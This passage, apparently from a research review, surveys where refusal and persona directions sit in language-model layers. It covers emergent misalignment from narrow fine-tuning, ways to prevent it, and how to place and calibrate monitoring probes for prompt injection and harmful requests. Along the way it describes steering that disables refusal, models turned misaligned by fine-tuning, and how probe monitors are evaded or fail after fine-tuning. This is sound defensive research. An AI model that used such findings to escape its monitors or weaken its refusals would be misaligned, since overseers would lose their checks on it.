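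The overlap between the compliant persona and refusal is another problem. The prompts that defined the persona contrasted open, detailed answers with evasion and refusal, so some connection between the two directions was inevitable. They are still far from exact opposites, with a cosine similarity at layer 20 of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean opposite. The researchers also removed the persona direction only from models they had steered along it, so they did not establish how much this gate matters in ordinary use.

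### Training method, model family and size

Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction came from very different depths in different models. The relative depth ranged from 0.26 in Llama-2 70B to 0.78 in Qwen 72B, with a median of 0.56. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the relative depth in Llama-2 was 0.44 at 7 billion parameters, 0.65 at 13 billion and 0.26 at 70 billion. The average was 0.44 for the seven models that had undergone preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between answers, and 0.62 for the six aligned by ordinary fine-tuning. But the first group contained only Gemma and Llama models and the second only Qwen and Yi, so the comparison can't separate training method from model family.

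*Beyond Shallow Alignment* describes a more controlled test of three ways to train a model to refuse: imitating good answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and a preference method called ORPO. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem used these methods on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The two imitation methods used the same prompts, but ORPO requires pairs of good and bad answers, so its dataset was somewhat different.

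The training method affected where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations. With plain imitation and ORPO, its relative size peaked at layers 22 to 27 of 32 in Llama and 22 to 30 of 36 in Qwen. With reasoning, it rose gradually in both models without a sharp peak. The model family also mattered, since ORPO produced a much later peak in Gemma. Patching between harmful and harmless prompts, however, had its largest effect in late layers for every method and model. This agreement is weak evidence about where refusal is computed, because a late patch includes what earlier layers computed.

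The two measures also identified different layers for intervention. In the Gemma model trained by plain imitation, the direction was largest at layers 27 to 31, while patching had the most effect at layers 37 to 41. Strengthening refusal at the earlier layers cut the attack success rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 4.6 at the later layers. In the equivalent Qwen model, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points. So both the training method and the model family can change how refusal varies across layers, but there is no good evidence that model size has a consistent effect.

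### What "the layer of refusal" refers to

Estimates of where refusal is located vary at least as much between methods as between models. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are closely related and both have 32 layers, yet the estimates for them range across most of those layers.

| Model | Method | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Similarity of prompt pairs, then scaling (Li, Yao and colleagues) | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 |
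| Llama-3-8B | Most effective refusal direction (Arditi and colleagues) | 12 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Patching a fine-tuned model (Lee and colleagues) | About 14 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Removing a persona direction (Zhong and Li) | 20–22 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation or ORPO | Largest refusal direction (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*) | 22–27 | 0.69–0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Features for refusal wording (Khindkar and Povarova) | 31 | 0.74 |
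| Gemma-2-9B, imitation | Patching between prompts (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*) | 37–41 | 0.88–0.98 |

"The layer of refusal" can therefore mean several different things. The first row concerns recognition, the next two the point at which a usable refusal signal exists, and the later ones mostly how the model maintains that signal or puts it into words. The labels are also inconsistent across studies. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* calls the layers where the direction is largest "recognition" layers, but in Gemma these are well past the middle of the model, far deeper than the layers where Li, Yao and colleagues place recognition in Llama. A layer number from one of these studies is useful for choosing where to intervene only if the intervention targets the same stage.

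## Where personas sit and how to prevent unwanted ones

A persona is a pattern of behaviour, such as flattery, recklessness or malice, that a model shows across many topics. An unwanted persona can appear when a developer fine-tunes a model on bad answers about a single subject. It can also weaken safeguards, since steering along a persona direction stopped Zhong and Li's models from refusing.

### Extracting a persona direction

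The standard procedure comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. To find a direction for a trait such as sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), researchers write five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt, giving 200 answers. The researchers average the residual stream at one layer over the tokens of each answer and, as with the refusal direction, take the difference between the means of the two groups. The answers differ in content as well as persona, so the direction may partly reflect what the model wrote.

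*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares a model's activations on the same text under different prompts. The model writes an answer under a neutral prompt, then processes that answer twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless author and once after one describing a cautious author. Because the answer is the same, any difference in its activations must come from the prompts. This shows that the model represents the kind of author the prompt describes, but not that it would behave like that author.

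### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The behavior largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers call the effect *emergent misalignment* and have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and legal advice.

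Most studies measure emergent misalignment by asking open questions and having another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, so rates from different studies are not comparable. Betley and colleagues, for example, found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48.

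A common explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model already has a representation of a bad character, and that fine-tuning on narrow bad data strengthens it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) disputes how robust the effect is. A few good examples seemed to cure the misaligned models permanently, but once the researchers equalised the lengths of the training answers, the models could become misaligned again. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. However, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment in all four models they tried, on each of three subjects, at rates of 17 to 35%.

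### Which layers carry a persona

Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active after misaligned fine-tuning than after harmless fine-tuning on the same subject. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation stood out most in the middle layers. Features in earlier layers mostly concerned the structure of the prompt, and those in later layers the structure of the output. The researchers then steered about 30 candidate features per model. A fifth of them, all in the middle layers, could make a well-behaved model misaligned. Steering one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. But they examined only two or three layers per model and did most of their steering in the middle ones, so they could easily have missed effective features elsewhere.

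Izawa and colleagues extracted a persona direction before and after each attention and MLP part in every layer of two models, and measured how much it changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction in the residual stream drifted gradually, turned abruptly when the attention part of layer 20 added its output, and then stayed almost constant to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same happened at layer 14. Steering the attention output at these layers strongly increased the trait, while steering MLP outputs had little effect at any depth. Three attention heads in each model accounted for most of the effect. This is good evidence for where a persona set by a system prompt enters the residual stream, but one created by fine-tuning might enter somewhere else.

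In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) therefore studied fine-tuned models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked attention heads by how far each head's output moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads, in layers 18 and 21, were among the top five in all three copies. They searched only the layers before layer 23, so they could not have found heads in layer 23 or later.

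| Model | Layers | Where the persona appears | Relative depth | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 | 0.34 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | Izawa and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 15 | 0.54 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 0.71 | Izawa and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 20 | 0.48 | Vetter and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 31 | 0.50 | Vetter and colleagues |
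| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 18 and 21 | 0.50–0.58 | Haseeb and Tahir |

### Training different layers

These results suggest which layers to steer, but not which layers to train. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested that directly. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice about that subject and about others. Across many training settings, the two rates were related by

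$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The slope β describes how quickly bad behaviour on other subjects increases as the model learns the bad behaviour it is trained on.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly moved models along the same line, so they spread the behaviour less only when they learned it less well. Training only three consecutive layers changed the slope. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and training the last three gave 0.37. Training the last three gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

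This experiment is the most informative about depth of all the persona experiments here, because only the location of the training changed. It also suggests that the best layer for steering is a poor guide to training. Steering Qwen2.5-14B produced the most unsafe answers at a middle layer, but the slope under steering followed no consistent trend with depth. The result doesn't extend to every persona, since sycophancy spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers were trained. A developer who wants to limit the spread of unsafe behaviour could try training only the last layers, but this might reduce ordinary performance, because it worked so badly for maths in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

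### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf tried to prevent emergent misalignment by removing the persona from the activations during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning the model, Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, Nadaf extracted persona directions for medicine, finance, sport and code. The four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model represents a reckless author in much the same way whatever the subject.

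For the intervention, Nadaf extracted up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. Together, the directions at one layer form a *subspace*. With these directions as the columns of a matrix Q, every pass through the model during training replaced the residual stream h at that layer with

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

This deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and stops the training signal from passing back through those directions to earlier layers. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice with this intervention on, then tested it with the intervention off. The table compares this with two other ways of using the same subspace.

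| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Persona subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On activations, during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| On activations, after training | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| On the weight gradient, during training | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |

The zero misalignment rate is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. Misalignment also stayed near zero after a second pass through the data, and after fine-tuning on sports advice instead. When Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original model, which had no bad training, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. Adding a random direction of the same strength produced no misaligned answers as long as the model remained coherent.

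The first two rows use the same layers and differ in timing. Removing the subspace during training prevented the misalignment, while removing it from a finished model eliminated only about a third of it. Timing therefore matters a great deal, but the experiment provides much less evidence about depth because Nadaf did not repeat it at other layers. Layers 18, 24 and 30 were enough, but others might have worked equally well.

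The third row shows that the kind of intervention also matters. In that version, Nadaf removed the subspace from each weight update, so the matrices writing to the residual stream could not change along it, but the model still became misaligned. Presumably, training can activate an existing persona by changing weights that do not point along its directions. The comparison is not exact, because this version trained only two types of weight matrix and the first trained seven.

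### What the prevention costs

The intervention also removed the behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach. The model gave the expected bad financial advice 90.2% of the time without the intervention and 0% with it. Losing that behaviour is hardly a problem in itself, but the model may no longer be able to represent a bad character at all, which a novelist or a safety tester might need. Nadaf did not test this, or the model's general abilities. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same intervention, but this is weak reassurance because the score for that behaviour partly measures alignment, which the intervention raises.

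The random control is also imperfect because a random subspace contains much less of the model's normal activity than the persona subspace does, so removing it disturbs the model less. A fairer control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses just as much. The persona subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's normal assistant character, but Nadaf ruled out this overlap as the explanation, since removing only the part that doesn't overlap still gave 0.0%.

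All of these results come from a single model, trained with LoRA. That model did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' original finding that insecure code causes more misalignment than the same code with an educational framing. Misalignment rates were 1.8 to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% with the educational framing.

### Preventive steering and the risk of pushing the wrong way

Chen and colleagues' *preventive steering* takes the opposite approach, adding the persona direction during fine-tuning. Because the activations already contain the trait, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer stops adding the direction when training ends.

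*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with persona vectors during training reduced emergent misalignment by about 95%, although the researchers preferred mixing carefully selected safety examples into the data. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker effect on the trait that the training data demonstrated. Fine-tuning on sycophantic or hallucinated answers raised the corresponding trait to between 89 and 100%. At the strongest setting, preventive steering reduced sycophancy to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models.

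The steering also affected refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, preventive steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger change than in hallucination itself. In Llama, steering against sycophancy raised that rate from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from one run. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, which they took from earlier work on steering finished models, and chose the layers for the 14-billion-parameter model by relative depth. They did not test whether steering other layers during training would have worked better.

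Subtracting the direction during training, instead of removing it completely, can backfire. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, subtracted it while fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, while subtracting random directions left it at or below the original rate. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the subtraction by pushing the model harder towards the persona. When the subtraction stops, the extra push remains. If the direction is removed completely, as in Nadaf's work, pushing along it at that layer cannot lower the training loss.

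Blocking a persona at one layer can work for a short fine-tuning run but fail in a longer one. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) penalised Llama-3.1-8B whenever fine-tuning strengthened selected misalignment features at layer 20. This reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, and the model still learned the narrow bad advice almost as well as it did without the penalty. Misalignment returned with longer training, and they found evidence that the model had begun to use other features or layers.

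### LoRA and full fine-tuning can move a model in opposite directions

The training method can matter as much as the layer. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They then measured the cosine between the change in activations and a misalignment persona direction in the late layers, where a positive value means movement towards the persona.

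| Method | Movement along the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

They suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. But full fine-tuning on *secure* code also moved the model away from the persona, by nearly as much on average, so the negative sign is a general effect of full fine-tuning on this model.

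Full fine-tuning is not always safe. On bad medical advice, it made about 22% of the same model's answers misaligned. The pattern for code also depended on model size, since 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed little misalignment at any LoRA rank. Mukherjee and colleagues used openly unsafe advice and found that LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar slopes in Qwen2.5-14B. The two results are compatible if the method matters mainly when the harm in the data is hidden, but nobody has tested both kinds of data with both methods across these sizes.

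Preventing an unwanted persona does not have to destroy the narrow skill, at least when that skill is writing insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the late layers during LoRA training. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model wrote insecure code about as often in both cases (8.0% and 10.4%). This was a single run, and the reduction was far from complete.

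### Acting during training or editing afterwards

Nadaf tried to repair a finished model by editing its weights, but the attempts failed. Subtracting the persona component from the fine-tuned weight changes had no useful effect, since it made up only 0.3% of the total change. Nadaf also edited the matrices that write to the residual stream so that they could no longer write along the persona subspace. But when Nadaf extracted the subspace again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear. Adding the persona direction to the activations still produced misalignment at the same strength as before.

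The last of these tests supplies the direction from outside, so it mainly shows that later layers still respond to it. The re-formed subspace is stronger evidence that the model can still represent the persona. But all the edits used essentially the same method to turn activation directions into weight changes, and Nadaf judged them by the probabilities of fixed answers, without having the model generate new ones. A better-chosen weight edit might still work.

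Changing the activations of a finished model has worked better. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those of the original model, which reduced misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing random heads in the same layers reduced it much less, though the test used only nine questions. Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment in Gemma 2 9B to about 1% by steering against one feature. Drake and Eberstadt cut misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% by removing the persona direction from the most effective group of layers. Removing it from every layer cut misalignment to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

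These repairs have to run every time the model produces an answer, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Prevention during training is the better option for a developer who controls the fine-tuning, because its effect is in the weights and needs no special software afterwards. The middle layers are a reasonable place to start, but the developer should compare several choices of layer and train for longer than planned to see whether the persona comes back.

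The same comparison should include *inoculation*, a simpler method in which the developer adds to the training examples a prompt that presents the bad behaviour as requested and legitimate. Drake and Eberstadt found that this reduced misalignment in their LoRA model from 4.75% to 0.0% without the need to choose a layer, although the model also learned less of the insecure coding.

None of these methods is a proven defence for public weights, because an attacker who has the weights also controls the fine-tuning. Nadaf considered building a constraint into the weights to withstand hostile fine-tuning, but did not pursue this after the weight-editing experiments failed. An attacker could also add a persona direction to the activations without any training.

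## Choosing the layer for a monitoring probe

A company that hosts a model can monitor it for bad behaviour as well as trying to prevent it. A probe suits this job because it reads activations the model already computes, so it needs little enough extra compute to run on every request. In practice, probes are a tool for the host, because someone running downloaded weights can leave them out, and a developer using another company's model through an API normally can't access the activations.

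The evidence favours choosing a probe's layer by testing every layer, rather than defaulting to the one where researchers located the behaviour. The host defines what the probe should detect, collects harmless examples that otherwise match the harmful ones, and trains a probe at every layer. It then chooses a layer by testing the probes on kinds of data that the training did not include, sets the alarm threshold on normal traffic, and repeats the tests after every fine-tune.

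### Defining the target and matching the harmless examples

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples, which may not be what the developer intended. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied this in probes for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes in many of its products.

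Kale and Vishwanath counted a text as an injection if it asked the agent to do something its user had not requested. Their labels record whether the agent has just read an injection, not whether it obeys. A developer who wanted to predict obedience would need different labels and might choose a different layer.

Researchers usually train these probes on simulated agent runs that contain an attack. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent has read the injected text, and the negative examples are the other moments in the same runs. The probes reach an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But Kale and Vishwanath reached 0.91 to 0.98 without the model's activations, using a classifier with seven inputs such as the number of messages in the conversation and the length of the latest tool output. Injections came at predictable points and made the text longer, so a probe could score well by tracking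 position or length.

To remove these shortcuts, they added two kinds of matched negatives to the training data. A *clean twin* comes from the same point in a run of the same task without the injection. A *look-alike* contains a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The table gives medians over six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, tested on new tasks in familiar applications.

| Probe | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | AUROC, attack against clean twin |
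|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 0.87 |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 0.92 |
| New classifier, matched negatives added | 17% | 11% | 0.98 |

Each kind of negative mainly reduced false alarms on inputs of that kind. With only clean twins added, the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes, and with only look-alikes added, it still flagged 37% of clean twins. In applications that the training data did not cover, the new probe raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

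Other targets need their own matched negatives. A probe for deception can fire on any conversation about deception, even when the model's reply is honest. A probe for cyberattacks needs harmless security questions among its negatives, such as how a past breach happened.

### Why the layer with the best score can be a poor choice

A probe may do almost equally well at most layers when it is tested on data that resembles its training data. Kale and Vishwanath held out 20% of their training tasks to choose a layer and found scores near 1.0 at most depths. The small differences between these scores could easily be due to chance, so they treated every layer within 0.005 of the best score as tied and chose the one closest to the middle of the model.

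A probe on a layer near the input can work much like a list of suspicious words, because the residual stream there still consists largely of the vectors for individual tokens, plus whatever a few attention layers have mixed in. Such a probe scores well on held-out prompts from the same source, so the weakness appears only when the wording changes.

Kale and Vishwanath's results fit this explanation. When they trained probes on two applications and tested them on two others, the probes on the earliest layers transferred worst, although they did not examine what those probes had learned. They also trained a text classifier that counts words and pairs of words. Trained with matched negatives, it separated the formatted attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. But in new applications, it flagged none of the plain-text attacks at the default threshold.

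A word-count classifier is therefore a useful baseline for every layer in the sweep. If a probe cannot beat it on a new kind of data, reading that layer gives the host little extra accuracy. The data for choosing the layer should also differ from the training data in a way that matters in use, such as the application, the type of attack or the length of the prompt. With four applications, a developer could train on two, choose the layer on the third and report results on the fourth.

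### Best layers for different targets and models

Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, looked for a probe that would work across many fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-70B, including some that attackers had trained to answer harmful requests written in cipher. Probes on most middle layers worked about equally well, and accuracy fell only at the very start and end of the model. The researchers chose layer 32 of 80 because it scored marginally higher than the rest.

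Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found no such agreement when they tried to predict hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict, from the activations just before each answer began, whether the answer would be right.

| What the probe detects | Model | Best layer (relative depth) |
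|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests to fine-tuned copies | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.40, with most middle layers about equal |
| Prompt injection in new applications | Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemma-4-31B | Middle |
| Prompt injection in new applications | Two Nemotron models | Middle layer is 0.04 AUROC below the best |
| Prompt injection in new applications | Qwen3.5-9B | Early; middle layer is 0.08 below the best |
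| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-2 Small | 0.09 |
| Wrong trivia answers | Pythia-6.9B | 0.25 |
| Wrong trivia answers | Pythia-160M | 0.45 |
| Wrong trivia answers | Pythia-1.4B | 0.47 |
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-2 XL | 0.59 |
| Wrong trivia answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 |

The table leaves out Pythia-410M, whose best layer was at the very start of the stack. Roy and colleagues suspect this result may come from an error in how they extracted the activations.

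The wide range for trivia answers probably overstates how much the best layer varies. The best AUROC for any model was only 0.73, and the weakest model's best was 0.58. When AUROC is this close to chance, a difference of a few hundredths can determine which layer scores highest, and the sampling error with 500 questions is about that large. In the five largest models, the probability that the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did, although the probe has the advantage of working before the model has written anything.

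Roy and colleagues also tried to correct the wrong answers by steering along the probe's direction at its best layer. They tested six steering strengths in each model and corrected no answers. This is another case in which a good layer for detection was no use for control, but the test was hard because steering can't produce an answer the model never learned.

Youstra and colleagues' probe was far more accurate, at 96.8 to 99.5% on three codes absent from the training data. But their test had no harmless messages written in code, so a probe could do very well by flagging anything in code, or by recognising models that an attacker had fine-tuned. These extra differences between the classes might also explain why they found at least 100 orthogonal directions that each separated the two classes almost perfectly. If the classes differ in many ways, many directions and many layers will separate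 them. The broad plateau is therefore weaker evidence about harmfulness than it first appears.

A middle layer is a sensible first guess for a new probe. It was the best choice, or close to it, in most of the tests where the probes worked well. Qwen3.5-9B was the exception, which is a good reason to still run the layer sweep.

### What Google tested for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that informed the probes Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The experimental probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and all read a single layer halfway through the model. The probes in Google's products may read a different layer. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with ones that read every layer, which other researchers have used, and they list this as a limitation.

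A probe that reads several layers may not do much better than one that reads a single layer. When Roy and colleagues concatenated the activations from several layers, AUROC rose by less than 0.01, and averaging the layers lowered it. But their signal was already weak, so the result may not apply to a probe for cyberattacks.

Kramár and colleagues used the same layer throughout and focused on how a probe should combine its scores for each token in a prompt. They trained on short prompts, then tested on prompts of up to about a million tokens in which a harmful request might take up only a few lines.

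| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

A probe at a good layer can fail almost completely because of how it combines information across tokens. Averaging over a million tokens hides a short harmful passage, while taking the maximum over short windows preserves it. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. Someone who deliberately disguises a request can still get past many probes, including these.

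### Why a readable layer is not the location of refusal

Lee and colleagues found that harmfulness probes separate the same prompts nearly as well in base models as in safety-trained ones, so these probes are weak evidence of where a model's safety training is, though they are sometimes used that way. They gave each base model and its safety-trained version the same tokens and trained a separate probe on each model at each of four depths. Each cell below gives the base model's AUROC, then the safety-trained model's.

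| Model | Depth 0.30 | Depth 0.45 | Depth 0.60 | Depth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915 / 0.958 | 0.944 / 0.972 | 0.936 / 0.971 | 0.937 / 0.965 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.907 / 0.946 | 0.932 / 0.970 | 0.944 / 0.976 | 0.944 / 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.931 / 0.961 | 0.941 / 0.969 | 0.943 / 0.972 | 0.943 / 0.969 |

These probes don't seem to be detecting refusal, because at every depth they scored only 0.026 to 0.043 lower on the base models than on the safety-trained ones. Vocabulary alone doesn't explain their scores either, because every base-model probe beat the word-count baseline by at least 0.061. Pretraining presumably teaches a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones because different text tends to follow them.

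The curves are also nearly flat. In the safety-trained Llama, probe AUROC varied by only 0.014 across the four depths, although patching restores refusal quite suddenly near the middle of the model. The probe results alone would give a developer no reason to single out that region.

A probe that works well is therefore no evidence that the model will refuse harmful requests. The host has to test refusal separately by giving the model such requests and checking its replies.

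### Setting the threshold on normal traffic

Many classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which can cause frequent false alarms when almost all traffic is harmless. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs would need a slower second check if every flagged output got one and 1% of outputs contained attacks. At the default threshold, the standard probe would flag 315,000 of every million outputs, and the probe trained with matched negatives would flag 74,000.

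They then set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of normal tool outputs, which requires no examples of attacks. In familiar applications, this cut the number of checks to about 20,000 per million for either probe. The probe with matched negatives still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. Most of that gain came from the better classifier, which caught 91% even with the standard data.

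The threshold was less reliable in new applications, where it flagged between 1% and 7% of normal outputs, depending on the model. Resetting it on each new application's traffic reduced this to between 1% and 3%, but the probe then caught only 74% of successful attacks, compared with 87% for the standard probe under the same rule. A strict threshold excludes most clean twins anyway, so it hides much of the harm done by poor training data.

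Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by weighting each kind of error: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. They also tested a version with two thresholds, in which the probe classifies prompts with very low or very high scores and a language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars are wide.

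### How fine-tuning moves the scores

Fine-tuning a model can make a probe's threshold unreliable, even if the probe still ranks prompts correctly. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their six models on harmful examples, the original probes still had fairly high AUROCs, but the old thresholds often failed. They had trained the probes on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, and they tested each model at four depths after each of three fine-tuning runs.

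The probes beat the word-count baseline in 67 of the 72 measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC stayed at 0.892 or higher after every attack, with attacks using from 5 to 100 harmful examples. These results are somewhat inflated because the probes were tested on the same prompts they were trained on. On new prompts, tested only in Llama, AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the word-count baseline.

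With the old thresholds, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, and most results were near the low end. An example with invented numbers shows how a probe can have a high AUROC and a useless threshold. Suppose that the scores for harmless and harmful prompts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation σ of 1, and that their averages are μ₀ and μ₁. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

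where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Only the gap between the averages matters, so moving both curves by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged.

| Situation | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | Threshold | False alarms | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 3 | 0.983 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Both curves slide down by 3 | −3 | 0 | 0.983 | 1.5 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
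| Same curves, new threshold | −3 | 0 | 0.983 | −1.36 | 5.0% | 91.2% |
| Curves also move closer together | −3 | −1 | 0.921 | −1.36 | 5.0% | 63.9% |

After the slide, the probe ranks prompts as well as before but misses more than nine in ten harmful ones. Its accuracy is 53% on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts score above it fully fixes the problem in the third row. It helps much less in the last row, because the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap more there.

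The real results follow this pattern. The further the scores had moved, the less accurate the old threshold was (a rank correlation of −0.80). In several cases the monitor flagged almost nothing. On a test with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, it classified only about a third correctly, the same as if it had called every prompt harmless. A host that checked only for an increase in false alarms would miss this failure.

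### Recalibrating the probe

Lee and colleagues tried the same repair as in the example. They kept the probe's direction and set a new threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for 100 harmless prompts, so the host would need no harmful examples. They then tested it on 200 harmful prompts and another 100 harmless ones. The table shows the range of accuracy over three fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Depth 0.30 | Depth 0.45 | Depth 0.60 | Depth 0.75 |
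|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81–89% | 79–87% | 69–77% | 72–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 96–97% | 88–91% | 72–75% | 63–70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84–94% | 81–92% | 45–73% | 76–83% |

Recalibration raised accuracy for Llama in eight of twelve cases and lowered it in four. It also worsened some results for Qwen at a depth of 0.60.

After fine-tuning, the shallowest of the four depths gave the best results in all three models, although all four had looked almost equally good beforehand in the two models that were also in the base-model comparison. One possible reason is that fine-tuning usually changes later activations more. Another is that the test reused the probe's training prompts, which could favour layers where particular wording is easy to recognise. A host that expects frequent fine-tuning should include fine-tuned copies in its layer sweep, because the best layer for the original model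 may not be the best one afterwards.

On new prompts, again only in Llama, recalibration raised average accuracy from 60% to 71%, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. This is a real gain, but 71% is still poor for a monitor working alone. The false-alarm rate was 4 to 9%, compared with the intended 5%. Recalibration can also lower accuracy when the probe doesn't need repair, as it did by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points after a harmless fine-tune.

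A host should therefore keep a fixed set of harmless and harmful prompts and score them with the probe again after every fine-tune. If both groups' scores have shifted by about the same amount in the same direction, a new threshold may be enough. If the gap between the groups has narrowed, the host needs to retrain the probe or try another layer.

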